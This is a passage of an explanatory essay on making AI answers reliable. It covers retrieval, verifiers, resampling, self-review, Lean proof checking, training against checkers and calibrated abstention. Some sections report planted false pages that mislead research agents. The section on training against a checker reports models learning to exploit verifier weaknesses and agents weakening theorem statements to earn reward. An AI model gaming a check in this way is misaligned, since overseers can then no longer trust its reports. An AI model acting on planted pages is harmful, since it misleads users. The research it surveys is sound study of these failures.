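An error analysis of AI-Q traced 84.7% of the errors in its final reports to the orchestrator, the component that assembles them. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information and giving it original excerpts instead of the researcher's notes raised the share of properly supported claims by a modest 5%, without retraining any model.

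### False and planted pages

A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that retrieval only moves the problem from the model to its sources. If the botanist's page is wrong, a system that meets the other conditions will repeat the mistake and cite it. Lewis and colleagues conceded at the outset that Wikipedia, or any other source, will probably never be entirely factual.

Agents that search the open web sometimes rely on bad sources. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an agent's answers to health questions with and without Google Search. In most of the cases that the researchers reviewed, search made the agent more likely to accept risky treatments, often because it had found unreliable pages such as personal blogs. The Decoder reports that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common of the 5,380 sources in Oumi's test.

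Some sources are written by language models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used a detector on pages cited by AI search products and classified 27.8% of Copilot's citations as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-generated page may be accurate. But if a page contains a birthday that a model made up, a second model that retrieves the page gains no independent evidence of the date.

People can also plant false pages. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested this by adding credible-looking items that supported a chosen false conclusion to the material research agents could retrieve, while leaving the model, its instructions, its tools and the genuine sources unchanged. The study found that the added items could lead agents to false conclusions. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, a single false sentence was nearly always enough to mislead the model when it had no other information.

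Even true pages can mislead a search agent, and removing falsehoods from the collection would not remove them. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) tests search agents by adding factual pages that nearly match the question. A seller could mislead an agent in the same way with an accurate page for a product that meets most of a customer's requirements but not the important one.

These experiments put the pages directly into the search results. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), for example, used a mock search tool instead of manipulating real search rankings. Such tests can measure how a system responds to a bad page, but not how often a search engine that ranks sources well would return one.

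The best answer to the sceptic is that people can inspect and repair sources much more easily than a model's memory. Lewis and colleagues stressed that people could read and edit their collection because it was ordinary text. A model's parameters have no separate entry for each fact. When a public figure complained about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI told him that it couldn't correct the date. If the error had come from a page in a collection that OpenAI controlled, someone could have changed the page, and the next answer could have used the right date. A record of which page supplied each answer would also show which other answers relied on the same page and needed checking.

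This advantage is greatest for a hospital or law firm with its own documents. A company that searches the whole web can exclude a bad site, but it can't correct the site's pages, and copies may remain elsewhere. Labelling bad sources isn't always enough either. Westlaw puts a red flag on decisions that are no longer good law, but Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw its AI product state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the product generated its answer first and then removed citations to flagged cases, which would hide the sources of the claims most likely to be false.

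### If the fact and its page changed tomorrow

A product tracks the truth if its answers would change when the facts do. Lewis and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They listed 82 world leaders whose positions had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked their system questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" using a copy of Wikipedia from each date.

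| Copy of Wikipedia | Named the 2016 leader | Named the 2018 leader |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The language model was the same in both runs, so the change of collection must have caused the change in answers. A model answering from memory would have named the same people both times. The answers were still unreliable, since about 30% were wrong even with the matching copy.

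The experiment starts with what the page says, but the page also has to change when the fact does. If a country moved its capital, someone would have to update the page, the product would have to fetch the new version, and the search would have to rank it above many older pages that name the old capital. The model would then have to use the new claim in its answer, and the experiments on memory suggest that a model is least likely to follow a page that contradicts a famous fact.

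An error about American abortion law shows that the last step can fail even when the others succeed. In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, ending the "undue burden" standard for judging abortion restrictions. Two years later, Magesh and colleagues asked Ask Practical Law AI when that standard applies, and its answer described the standard as current law. The three articles it cited in support all discussed the reversal, and one had "the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

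## When a checker makes outputs more reliable

A verifier that compared Ask Practical Law AI's answer with the three articles it cited could have rejected the answer before a lawyer read it. In this generate-and-check design, a model proposes an answer, and the verifier either accepts it or has the model try again.

A checker helps most when checking an answer takes less work than producing it. Factoring 8,051 by trial division requires testing primes in order until one divides it, and the first that does is 83, the 23rd prime. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a single multiplication. But if someone's birthday is unpublished and the checker has no record of it, checking a date is exactly as hard as producing the correct one.

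### What acceptance is worth

Suppose a model is right with probability *p*, and a verifier accepts a share *a* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. The share *f* is the false acceptance rate. The chance that an accepted answer is right is then

$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right (*p* = 0.7). A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers (*a* = 0.95) and 20% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.2) will accept 665 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so 92% of the accepted answers are right. If a second verifier has the same rates and errs independently of the first, about 632 right answers and 12 wrong ones pass both, and 98% of the accepted answers are right. But the product then answers only 644 of the 1,000 questions and discards 68 right answers.

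A verifier that tends to miss the same errors the generator makes improves reliability much less. If *f* is 0.8, it accepts 240 of the 300 wrong answers, and only 73% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 70% without any check.

The rule is simpler in odds:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a}{f}$$

Each independent check that an answer passes multiplies the odds that it is right by *a*/*f*, which is 4.75 for the good verifier and about 1.2 for the one with shared blind spots. Lowering *f* usually helps more than raising *a*. Halving *f* to 0.1 raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 92% to 96%, while accepting every right answer barely changes it. The starting odds matter too. On hard questions that the model gets right 10% of the time, only 35% of the answers the good verifier accepts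 are right.

These numbers predict how a product will behave only under four conditions. The verifier must have independent evidence, such as a document or a calculation, so that it doesn't repeat the generator's mistakes. It must have a low false acceptance rate on the wrong answers this particular generator produces. Its specification must match the user's question, or the formula will count answers as right that don't address what the user asked. Finally, the rates must hold once developers start selecting outputs, or training the generator, to pass the check.

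### More attempts at the same question

A product can try again whenever the verifier rejects an answer. With the good verifier and *p* = 0.7, one attempt yields an accepted answer 72.5% of the time, and three attempts do so 98% of the time. But the accepted answer still has the same 92% chance of being right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability that the product ends up with a right answer after *N* attempts:

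$$S_N=\frac{pa}{s}\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big),\qquad s=pa+(1-p)f$$

The part in large brackets is the coverage, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. The fraction in front is the acceptance formula again, and more attempts don't change it.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on two sets of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a few unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The researchers collected dozens or hundreds of programs per task from each model, used the original tests as the verifier, and then ran much larger test suites to see which accepted programs worked. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger suites more often. In many cases, no number of attempts was enough for a weaker model to match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

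They also found that the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. The model gets an answer accepted on easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. The table shows the effect for the good verifier when the model is right 70% of the time on half of the questions and 10% on the other half.

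| Attempts allowed | Coverage, easy half | Coverage, hard half | Coverage, all questions | Right among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 27.5% | 50% | 76% |
| 3 | 98% | 62% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | 100% | 96% | 98% | 64% |

Whether extra attempts are worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and if the harm is great enough, it is best to make no attempts at all. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested.

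Those models are now old, but newer work supports the general point. Iyengar found no fixed rule that worked in every setting. Always using the strongest model, always adding checks, and several other rules each had a setting where they did at least 2.5 percentage points worse than the best choice in hindsight. Measuring the generator and verifier on a small labelled sample, then using the formula to plan, came within 0.8 points of the best choice.

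A check can lower the number of right answers. A software repair agent solved 32.5% of a set of real problems with one attempt at each. When a language model screened its repairs, it solved 25.1%, because the screen rejected good repairs and the agent could not try again.

### A model reviewing its own answer

The simplest check is to ask the model whether its answer is right. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two.

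Such a review can lower a strong model's accuracy because most of the model's answers are already right. At 95.5% accuracy, there are 21 right answers for every wrong one. A review that corrects half of the wrong answers still lowers accuracy if it makes more than 2.4% of the right ones wrong.

Later models do better, at least with slips. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the written reasoning of several open models and let them continue. The models often recovered, sometimes by pointing out the error and sometimes by working around it without comment. Even models without special training in long reasoning did this, so Silver and colleagues suspect that such training strengthens an existing ability. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models without reasoning training failed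 to correct many errors in their own text that they corrected when the same text came from a user. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference.

Self-review is a reasonable check on a model's arithmetic and logic but a poor one on its facts. Redoing a sum is a new calculation and can expose a mistake, but generating a birthday again relies on the same learned information that produced the wrong date. An error planted in a model's reasoning is also easier to detect because it usually conflicts with the other steps, while a false claim the model has learned may be consistent with everything else it writes.

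### A second model

A model trained differently from the one it checks may still make the same mistakes. Iyengar analysed verdicts by eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1.8. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

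Collecting more verdicts didn't help on these problems. When the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges decided the verdict, the share of right answers accepted rose to 95.5%, but the share of wrong answers accepted also rose, to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of right ones. With 64 candidate answers per question, this increased the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. The judges' mistakes evidently overlapped less on science than on mathematics, which a developer could not have known without a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

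Giving the second model a narrower job can make its verdicts more useful. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system in which one component searches a solution for errors and another votes on whether each suspected error is real. Judging a specific objection to one line is easier than judging a whole proof. The system rejected a larger share of wrong solutions as it divided solutions into smaller parts, but this improvement eventually levelled off.

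### Checking claims against search results

A verifier can get independent evidence about factual claims from documents. A long answer contains many claims, so the usual method is to split it into separate statements, rewrite each one to make sense on its own, search for evidence, and have a model decide whether the results support the statement.

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a checker of this kind on about 16,000 claims that people had already labeled. It agreed with the people on 72% of them. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and found that the checker was right in 76. If it was also right whenever it agreed with the people, its overall accuracy was about 93%. That is an upper estimate, because both could have made the same mistake. The checker cost less than a twentieth as much as the human labelers.

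Suppose a biography contains 14 claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, and a checker deletes 80% of the false ones. Each original claim then has a 2% chance of being false and remaining in the biography. If the errors are independent, the share of biographies with no false claims rises from 23% to 75%. If the checker also deletes 5% of the true claims, each biography loses less than one true claim on average.

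Like retrieval, the method is limited by the quality of the collection it searches, and a verifier that reads the same page as the generator adds almost nothing. Finding no support for a claim about a little-known person is only weak evidence that it's false. A strict checker will therefore delete many true claims about such people, while a lenient one will let made-up ones through. Because the method checks claims one at a time, it can't detect an answer that misleads by leaving something out.

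### Running code

Running a program gives evidence that no model's opinion can supply, because the result depends on what the program does. But tests cover only a few inputs, so a faulty program can pass. Stroebl and colleagues describe a task that required a program to return only the positive numbers in a list. One program also converted every number to a whole number, so 2.5 became 2. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

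Tests can have more trouble catching a stronger model's mistakes. Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that weak models have more errors among their accepted programs, because weak models write many more wrong programs. For example, suppose the tests accept every right program, and the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%. Then about 97% of the strong model's accepted programs work, compared with 88% of the weak model's.

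Developers often have a model write the tests as well, but then the tests may not be independent of the program. Suppose a user's request wrongly states that every year divisible by four is a leap year. A model that accepts this will write a program that treats 1900 as a leap year, and tests generated from the same request will require that answer. *Verification Trap* (2026) measured how often such tests led a system to choose a wrong program when a right one was among its 64 candidates. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 didn't change this rate on one set of tasks with false premises, and lowered it by less than three percentage points on another.

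### Proof checkers

The strongest verifiers are proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq. An author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof. A false statement gets through only if the kernel has a bug or the axioms contradict one another, so the false acceptance rate is close to zero. The kernel also rejects sound arguments that leave out steps, but Stroebl and colleagues point out that a system can usually make up for this with more attempts.

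On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to *n* variables satisfies a given list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2<sup>n</sup> attempts, or about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100 variables. Under the hypothesis, the time needed by any method grows exponentially with *n*. The model found a method whose time grows more slowly. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the manuscript and the Lean files.

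The system that produced this proof contains a language model. Language models invent facts, such as people's birthdays, but that doesn't affect the theorem, because the kernel would have rejected a false step however plausible the model had made it look. A reader who distrusts both the model and OpenAI can run the kernel on the files. The case is a clear counterexample to the premise that a product inherits its model's insensitivity to truth.

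Proof checkers can also verify proofs that are too long for people to have the patience to check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a Lean proof of that theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean's kernel checked every intermediate theorem. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform for the work, says the proof is more than five times the size of Lean's main library of proofs. If each intermediate theorem had independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error, the probability that all of them were correct would have been about one in seven trillion.

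Scientific American reported in September 2026 that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of another OpenAI proof, about the equations of fluid flow. But the guarantee covers only claims that follow from definitions and axioms, which excludes a claim like the botanist's being born on 12 October.

### Proving the wrong statement

A kernel certifies the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement matches what they meant. This takes reading only a line or two for Fermat's Last Theorem, but it took an expert for the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the result in OpenAI's paper and concluded that it states the intended result correctly, although with a weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. He also calculated that the paper's algorithm amounts to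 trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. A kernel would not detect the mistake if someone took the theorem to mean that computers can now solve the problems it covers faster.

Small differences in a formal statement can change its meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its boundary points.) The first version is correct. The second omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes it false. The third changes the order of two phrases, so it says only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same. Lean accepts all three as well-formed, and it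 would accept a proof of the third even though that proof would not show that the function reaches a maximum.

When a language model translates ordinary mathematics into Lean, its errors can make false statements provable. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) altered reasoning steps to make them false and gave them to eight translation systems. A faithful translation of a false step should be impossible to prove, but many of the translations were provable. One altered step said that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51, where the right answer is 45. One system, Kimina, translated it with *x* as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the translated step was provable.

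All four systems fine-tuned for translation did this often, and the ones that translated correct steps best did it most. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it much less.

A tool for marking students' proofs shows how such corrections can arise. *LeanSide* (2026) reports that experts judged the translation into Lean unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean could not process the step as written, so the software revised it until Lean could, which repaired the mistake the tool was supposed to find. This happened even though the model was instructed to preserve the student's meaning when it was wrong.

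*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites an agent whose translations of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. About a third of the translations that compiled therefore meant something different from the original. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells software verification, so they have an interest in stressing the difficulty, but the independent experiments support their point.

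Proofs about software are also limited in scope. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They took existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash, and turned each one into a statement about every input up to a set size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and single-threaded programs on a model of Linux and one type of processor. Within those limits, a program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

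The proofs guarantee far more than testing can, and the work took only a few weeks. But an image library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle without crashing would satisfy the same proven statement, unless a test's internal checks ruled that out. The proofs also don't cover other entry points, or a real processor that behaves differently from the one modeled.

### Training against a checker

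Developers can use the verifier's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, as well as to filter a finished model's outputs. The best solution of the usual objective multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same reward by the same factor. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and the penalty for drifting from the old model is negligible, the trained model produces only answers that the verifier accepts. The ratio of right to wrong answers among them is the same as it was among the old model's accepted answers.

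The table applies this to the good verifier from the earlier example (*a* = 0.95, *f* = 0.2) and three types of question.

| | Model right 70% of the time | Model right 10% of the time | Model never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted before training | 72.5% | 27.5% | 20% |
| Accepted after training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right after training | 92% | 35% | 0% |

Training makes the model more accurate on questions it sometimes answered correctly before, but the verifier can no longer catch the errors that remain. Its false acceptance rate has risen from 20% to 100%, although the verifier itself hasn't changed. A developer who still used the old rate would calculate that 98% of accepted answers to the easiest questions were right, when the true figure is 92%. On questions the model can't answer, it has learned to give false answers that the verifier accepts, so the acceptance rate alone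 doesn't distinguish these questions from the ones it answers well.

Training can go worse than this calculation predicts, because a model that learns to fool the checker on one question can do the same on others. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses. The model that answered a question about an immigration attorney with correct facts about immigration law exploited such a weakness in a fact checker. In formal mathematics, Tolmach and Klaus note that an agent rewarded for getting a proof accepted has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove, for instance by adding an assumption that nothing satisfies.

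Picking the highest-scoring of many candidates puts similar pressure on a verifier, even without training. Iyengar tested a score that combines the outputs of many judges and scoring models. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for an answer chosen from those a judge had accepted. On the science questions, the top-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, worse than relying on one verdict from a single judge. Selection depends on how reliable the highest scores are, which a verifier's average accuracy doesn't measure.

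Developers can limit the damage by remeasuring the false acceptance rate whenever the generator changes. When Iyengar compared two Llama models, the larger one's wrong answers passed a fixed score threshold more often under 16 of 19 scoring models. After he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, the difference disappeared. Unit tests have no threshold to reset, so developers have to write new tests. They can also keep one verifier out of training and use it only to measure the result.

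In formal mathematics, people can write the statement to be proved and stop the model from editing it or adding axioms. The model then gets the reward only for a proof that the proof checker's kernel accepts, which is very hard to fake. No one can write such a statement in advance for a biography, so the reward has to come from a fallible judgement of the finished text.

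## When declining to answer makes the remaining answers reliable

If nobody has published a little-known botanist's birthday, no checker can confirm a date, so a product can be sure of avoiding a falsehood only by declining to answer. Declining at random would not make the remaining answers more reliable, because it would remove right and wrong answers at the same rate. Abstention improves reliability only if the withheld answers would have been wrong more often than the answers the product still gives.

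### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and an abstention earns nothing. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the rule of answering only above a confidence threshold to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out how a recognition system should trade errors against refusals. The threshold rises with the penalty for a wrong answer, from 50% at a penalty of 1 to 75% at 3 and 90% at 9.

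*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an injured person who asks how long they have to file a complaint for damages. Suppose a model is 80% sure of the deadline. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, answering scores 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 on average, so the product should answer. If missing the deadline is serious enough to justify a penalty of 9, answering scores −1.0 on average, and the product should refer the person to a lawyer instead.

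The same arithmetic applies to a whole product. If it answers a share *c* of questions and a share *e* of its answers are wrong, its average score per question is

$$c\,\big[1-(1+L)\,e\big]$$

A product that declines every question scores zero. A product scores above zero only if fewer than 1/(1 + *L*) of its answers are wrong. That threshold is 50%, 25% or 10% for the three penalties.

### Which answers to withhold

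Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. A confidence signal sorts the answers into five groups of 200, from most to least confident. The groups contain 198, 186, 160, 106 and 50 right answers, respectively. The table shows the results as the product releases more groups, starting with the most confident. The last three columns give the total score.

| Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
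|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1% | 196 | 192 | 180 |
| 40% | 16 | 4% | 368 | 336 | 240 |
| 60% | 56 | 9% | 488 | 376 | 40 |
| 80% | 150 | 19% | 500 | 200 | −700 |
| 100% | 300 | 30% | 400 | −200 | −2,000 |

The score is highest at 80% coverage when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, at 60% when it is 3 and at 40% when it is 9, as expected from Chow's rule. For example, 53% of the answers in the fourth group are correct, so releasing them raises the score when the threshold is 50% (a penalty of 1) but lowers it when the threshold is 75% (a penalty of 3).

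All of this depends on the signal ranking right answers above wrong ones. If it ranked them at random, 30% of the answers would be wrong at every level of coverage. With a penalty of 3, each answer would lose 0.2 points on average, so the system would score best by declining every question.

Real signals fall between these cases. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested six models on content moderation and kept half of each model's verdicts. Keeping the more confident half instead of a random half reduced the share of wrong verdicts from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 46.4% to 33.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

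To decide where to put the threshold, a developer needs calibrated confidence estimates as well as a good ranking. Terven and colleagues set thresholds of 65% and 85% and released only answers whose estimated chance of being right was higher. With the model's raw estimates, the system answered 71% of trivia questions and got 36% of those wrong, which is worse than answering nothing at these thresholds. Calibrating the estimates left the ranking unchanged, but the system then answered only 20% of the questions and got 23% of those wrong, which is slightly better than answering nothing.

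Differences in coverage also make it hard to compare systems. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives more right ones, but this doesn't show which is better at abstaining, because the second might also get 99% right on the 5% of questions it is most confident about. A fair test compares their error rates when both answer the same share of questions.

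### Signals of confidence

The simplest signal is the model's own statement of how sure it is. Zong and colleagues tested this on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many about obscure facts. When GPT-5 mini answered nearly everything, 53% of its answers were wrong. Keeping only the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence reduced the error rate to 32%. The signal was much weaker for a small Llama model, where keeping 45% of the answers reduced the error rate only from 68% to 57%.

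Token probabilities, usually averaged over the answer, are another signal. They did slightly worse on the same Llama model, with 60% of answers wrong at the same coverage, and they aren't available for many commercial models. They also reflect uncertainty about the wording as well as the fact. A model may put almost all its probability on one date for the botanist's birthday but split it between "12 October" and "October 12th".

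A developer can also ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it gives to "yes" as a measure of confidence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a self-check of this kind on two benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the self-check let Qwen-7B answer 46% of the questions at a 10% error rate, up from under 1%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on common misconceptions, the gain was small, and adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens worked better.

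Probes can read a signal from the model's activations, but a developer needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals to fit them. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model for accuracy often weakened its own confidence signals, but a probe refitted after training worked about as well as before.

Agreement between samples needs neither labels nor access to the internals. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced one version, semantic entropy, in 2023, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues built on it in 2024. The system samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

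$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c$$

where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of answers in group *c*. If ten samples all give 12 October, in whatever wording, *H* is 0. If seven give that date and the other three each give a different one, *H* is 0.94, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. The product abstains when *H* is too high. Zhang and colleagues compared signals across three models and three question sets. When token probabilities decided which answers to withhold, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. With semantic entropy, 85% were.

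*H* is also 0 if every sample gives the misprinted date of 21 October, so semantic entropy, like any other measure of agreement, misses an error that the model repeats every time.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A developer has to set the threshold before the product meets its users' questions. Conformal abstention does this with a calibration set, which is a collection of *n* questions with known answers. Suppose the developer will accept wrong answers on a share *α* of all questions. A simple version of the method lowers the threshold as far as possible while keeping

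$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where *k* is the number of calibration questions on which the product would give a wrong answer. The chance of a wrong answer to the next question is then at most *α*. Roughly, this works because the next question is equally likely to be any one of the *n* + 1 questions in the combined collection. Even if the product gets it wrong, it gets no more than *k* + 1 of them wrong.

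For the 1,000 questions in the table and a limit of 5%, *k* can be at most 49. The two most confident groups contain 16 wrong answers, so the product can release both and about 165 answers from the third. It then gets 49 of its 565 answers wrong, or 8.7%. The 5% limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions rather than of questions answered, as Terven and colleagues point out, so a product that answered one question in 20 and was always wrong would satisfy it.

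Other methods directly limit the error rate among answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) measures that rate on the calibration set at each threshold, adds a margin for chance, and picks the most permissive threshold at which the total stays within the limit. In the table, 16 of the first 400 answers are wrong, or 4%. If the developer had fixed that threshold in advance, we could be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 6%.

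Both guarantees assume that future questions resemble the calibration set closely enough to be exchangeable with it, meaning that the order of the questions carries no information. Terven and colleagues' experiment had no formal guarantee, but it shows what can happen when the questions change. They trained and calibrated an answer selector on one set of trivia questions. At the 65% threshold, 16% of its answers to new questions from that set were wrong. On a different set, Natural Questions, 46% were wrong, well above the 35% that the threshold was supposed to allow. This is partly because the marking software rejected some right answers that were worded differently.

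A developer can recalibrate on recent questions from real users, but someone has to establish the right answers first. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, so a product can stay within its error limit overall while often giving wrong answers about obscure people.

### Telling models what a mistake costs

A product can also tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer and let it decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues call a question that states its scoring an "open rubric" question. They tested four leading models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The notes to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) They ran each model alone and with the method that abstains when two sampled answers differ.

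The table gives average scores, first for the model alone and then with the method. A right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. With no penalty for wrong answers, the score equals accuracy.

| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring not stated, penalty 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
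| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered every model's accuracy when the question didn't mention scoring, so a developer who compared accuracy alone would reject it. It raised every score when the question stated a penalty of 1. It also raised accuracy slightly when the question stated that there was no penalty, but abstention didn't cause that gain, because for those questions the researchers replaced the rule for abstaining with one that chose the better of the two samples.

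Subtracting the second column of scores from the first gives the share of all questions that each model answered wrongly. With the method, Gemini 3 Pro answered 9% of questions wrongly instead of 28%, and 61% correctly instead of 71%. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from about 28% to 13%. Claude Opus 4.5 already declined about a third of the questions without the method, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell less, from about 45% to 37%.

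Kalai and colleagues also tested the models with stated penalties of 3 and 9. When run alone, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the threshold rose "in all cases but one", but not nearly enough. Two samples may also be too few when the penalty is high. At a penalty of 9, Gemini's filtered answers from the first test would still score about −0.2, because 13% of them were wrong and the break-even rate is 10%.

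Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. A developer could include one in a product's instructions to the model, but the wording can have unexpected effects. When Zong and colleagues simply told models to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 97% to 29% and the small Llama model's fell from 96% to 0.2%.

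The researchers' own prompt asked for a confidence figure, announced rewards and penalties, and added principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With it, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong. Ranking answers by stated confidence and keeping the top 56% gave a slightly lower error rate. The prompt worked better than ranking on the other two models, including the Llama model, where it reduced errors from 57% to 52%.

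The models didn't follow Chow's rule when told how their answers would be scored. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, a model should answer only if it is at least 70% sure. Raising the penalty to 100 moves that threshold to 99.4%, so GPT-5 mini should have stopped answering almost everything it got wrong. Instead, its error rate among answers hardly changed (41.8% and 42.5%). Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points reduced the error rate to 28.5%, although the model should never have answered with that reward.

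### How a model comes to answer anyway

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, for the point at which they commit to answering. They mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about a text that left out the necessary fact. Just before each model produced its first word, they compared its highest score for a token that begins a reply like "I don't know" with its highest score for any other token. This comparison correctly predicted in 97.6% of cases whether the model would answer.

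The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance, so the models contained some information about which questions were answerable. But on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the tokens that begin an answer scored higher.

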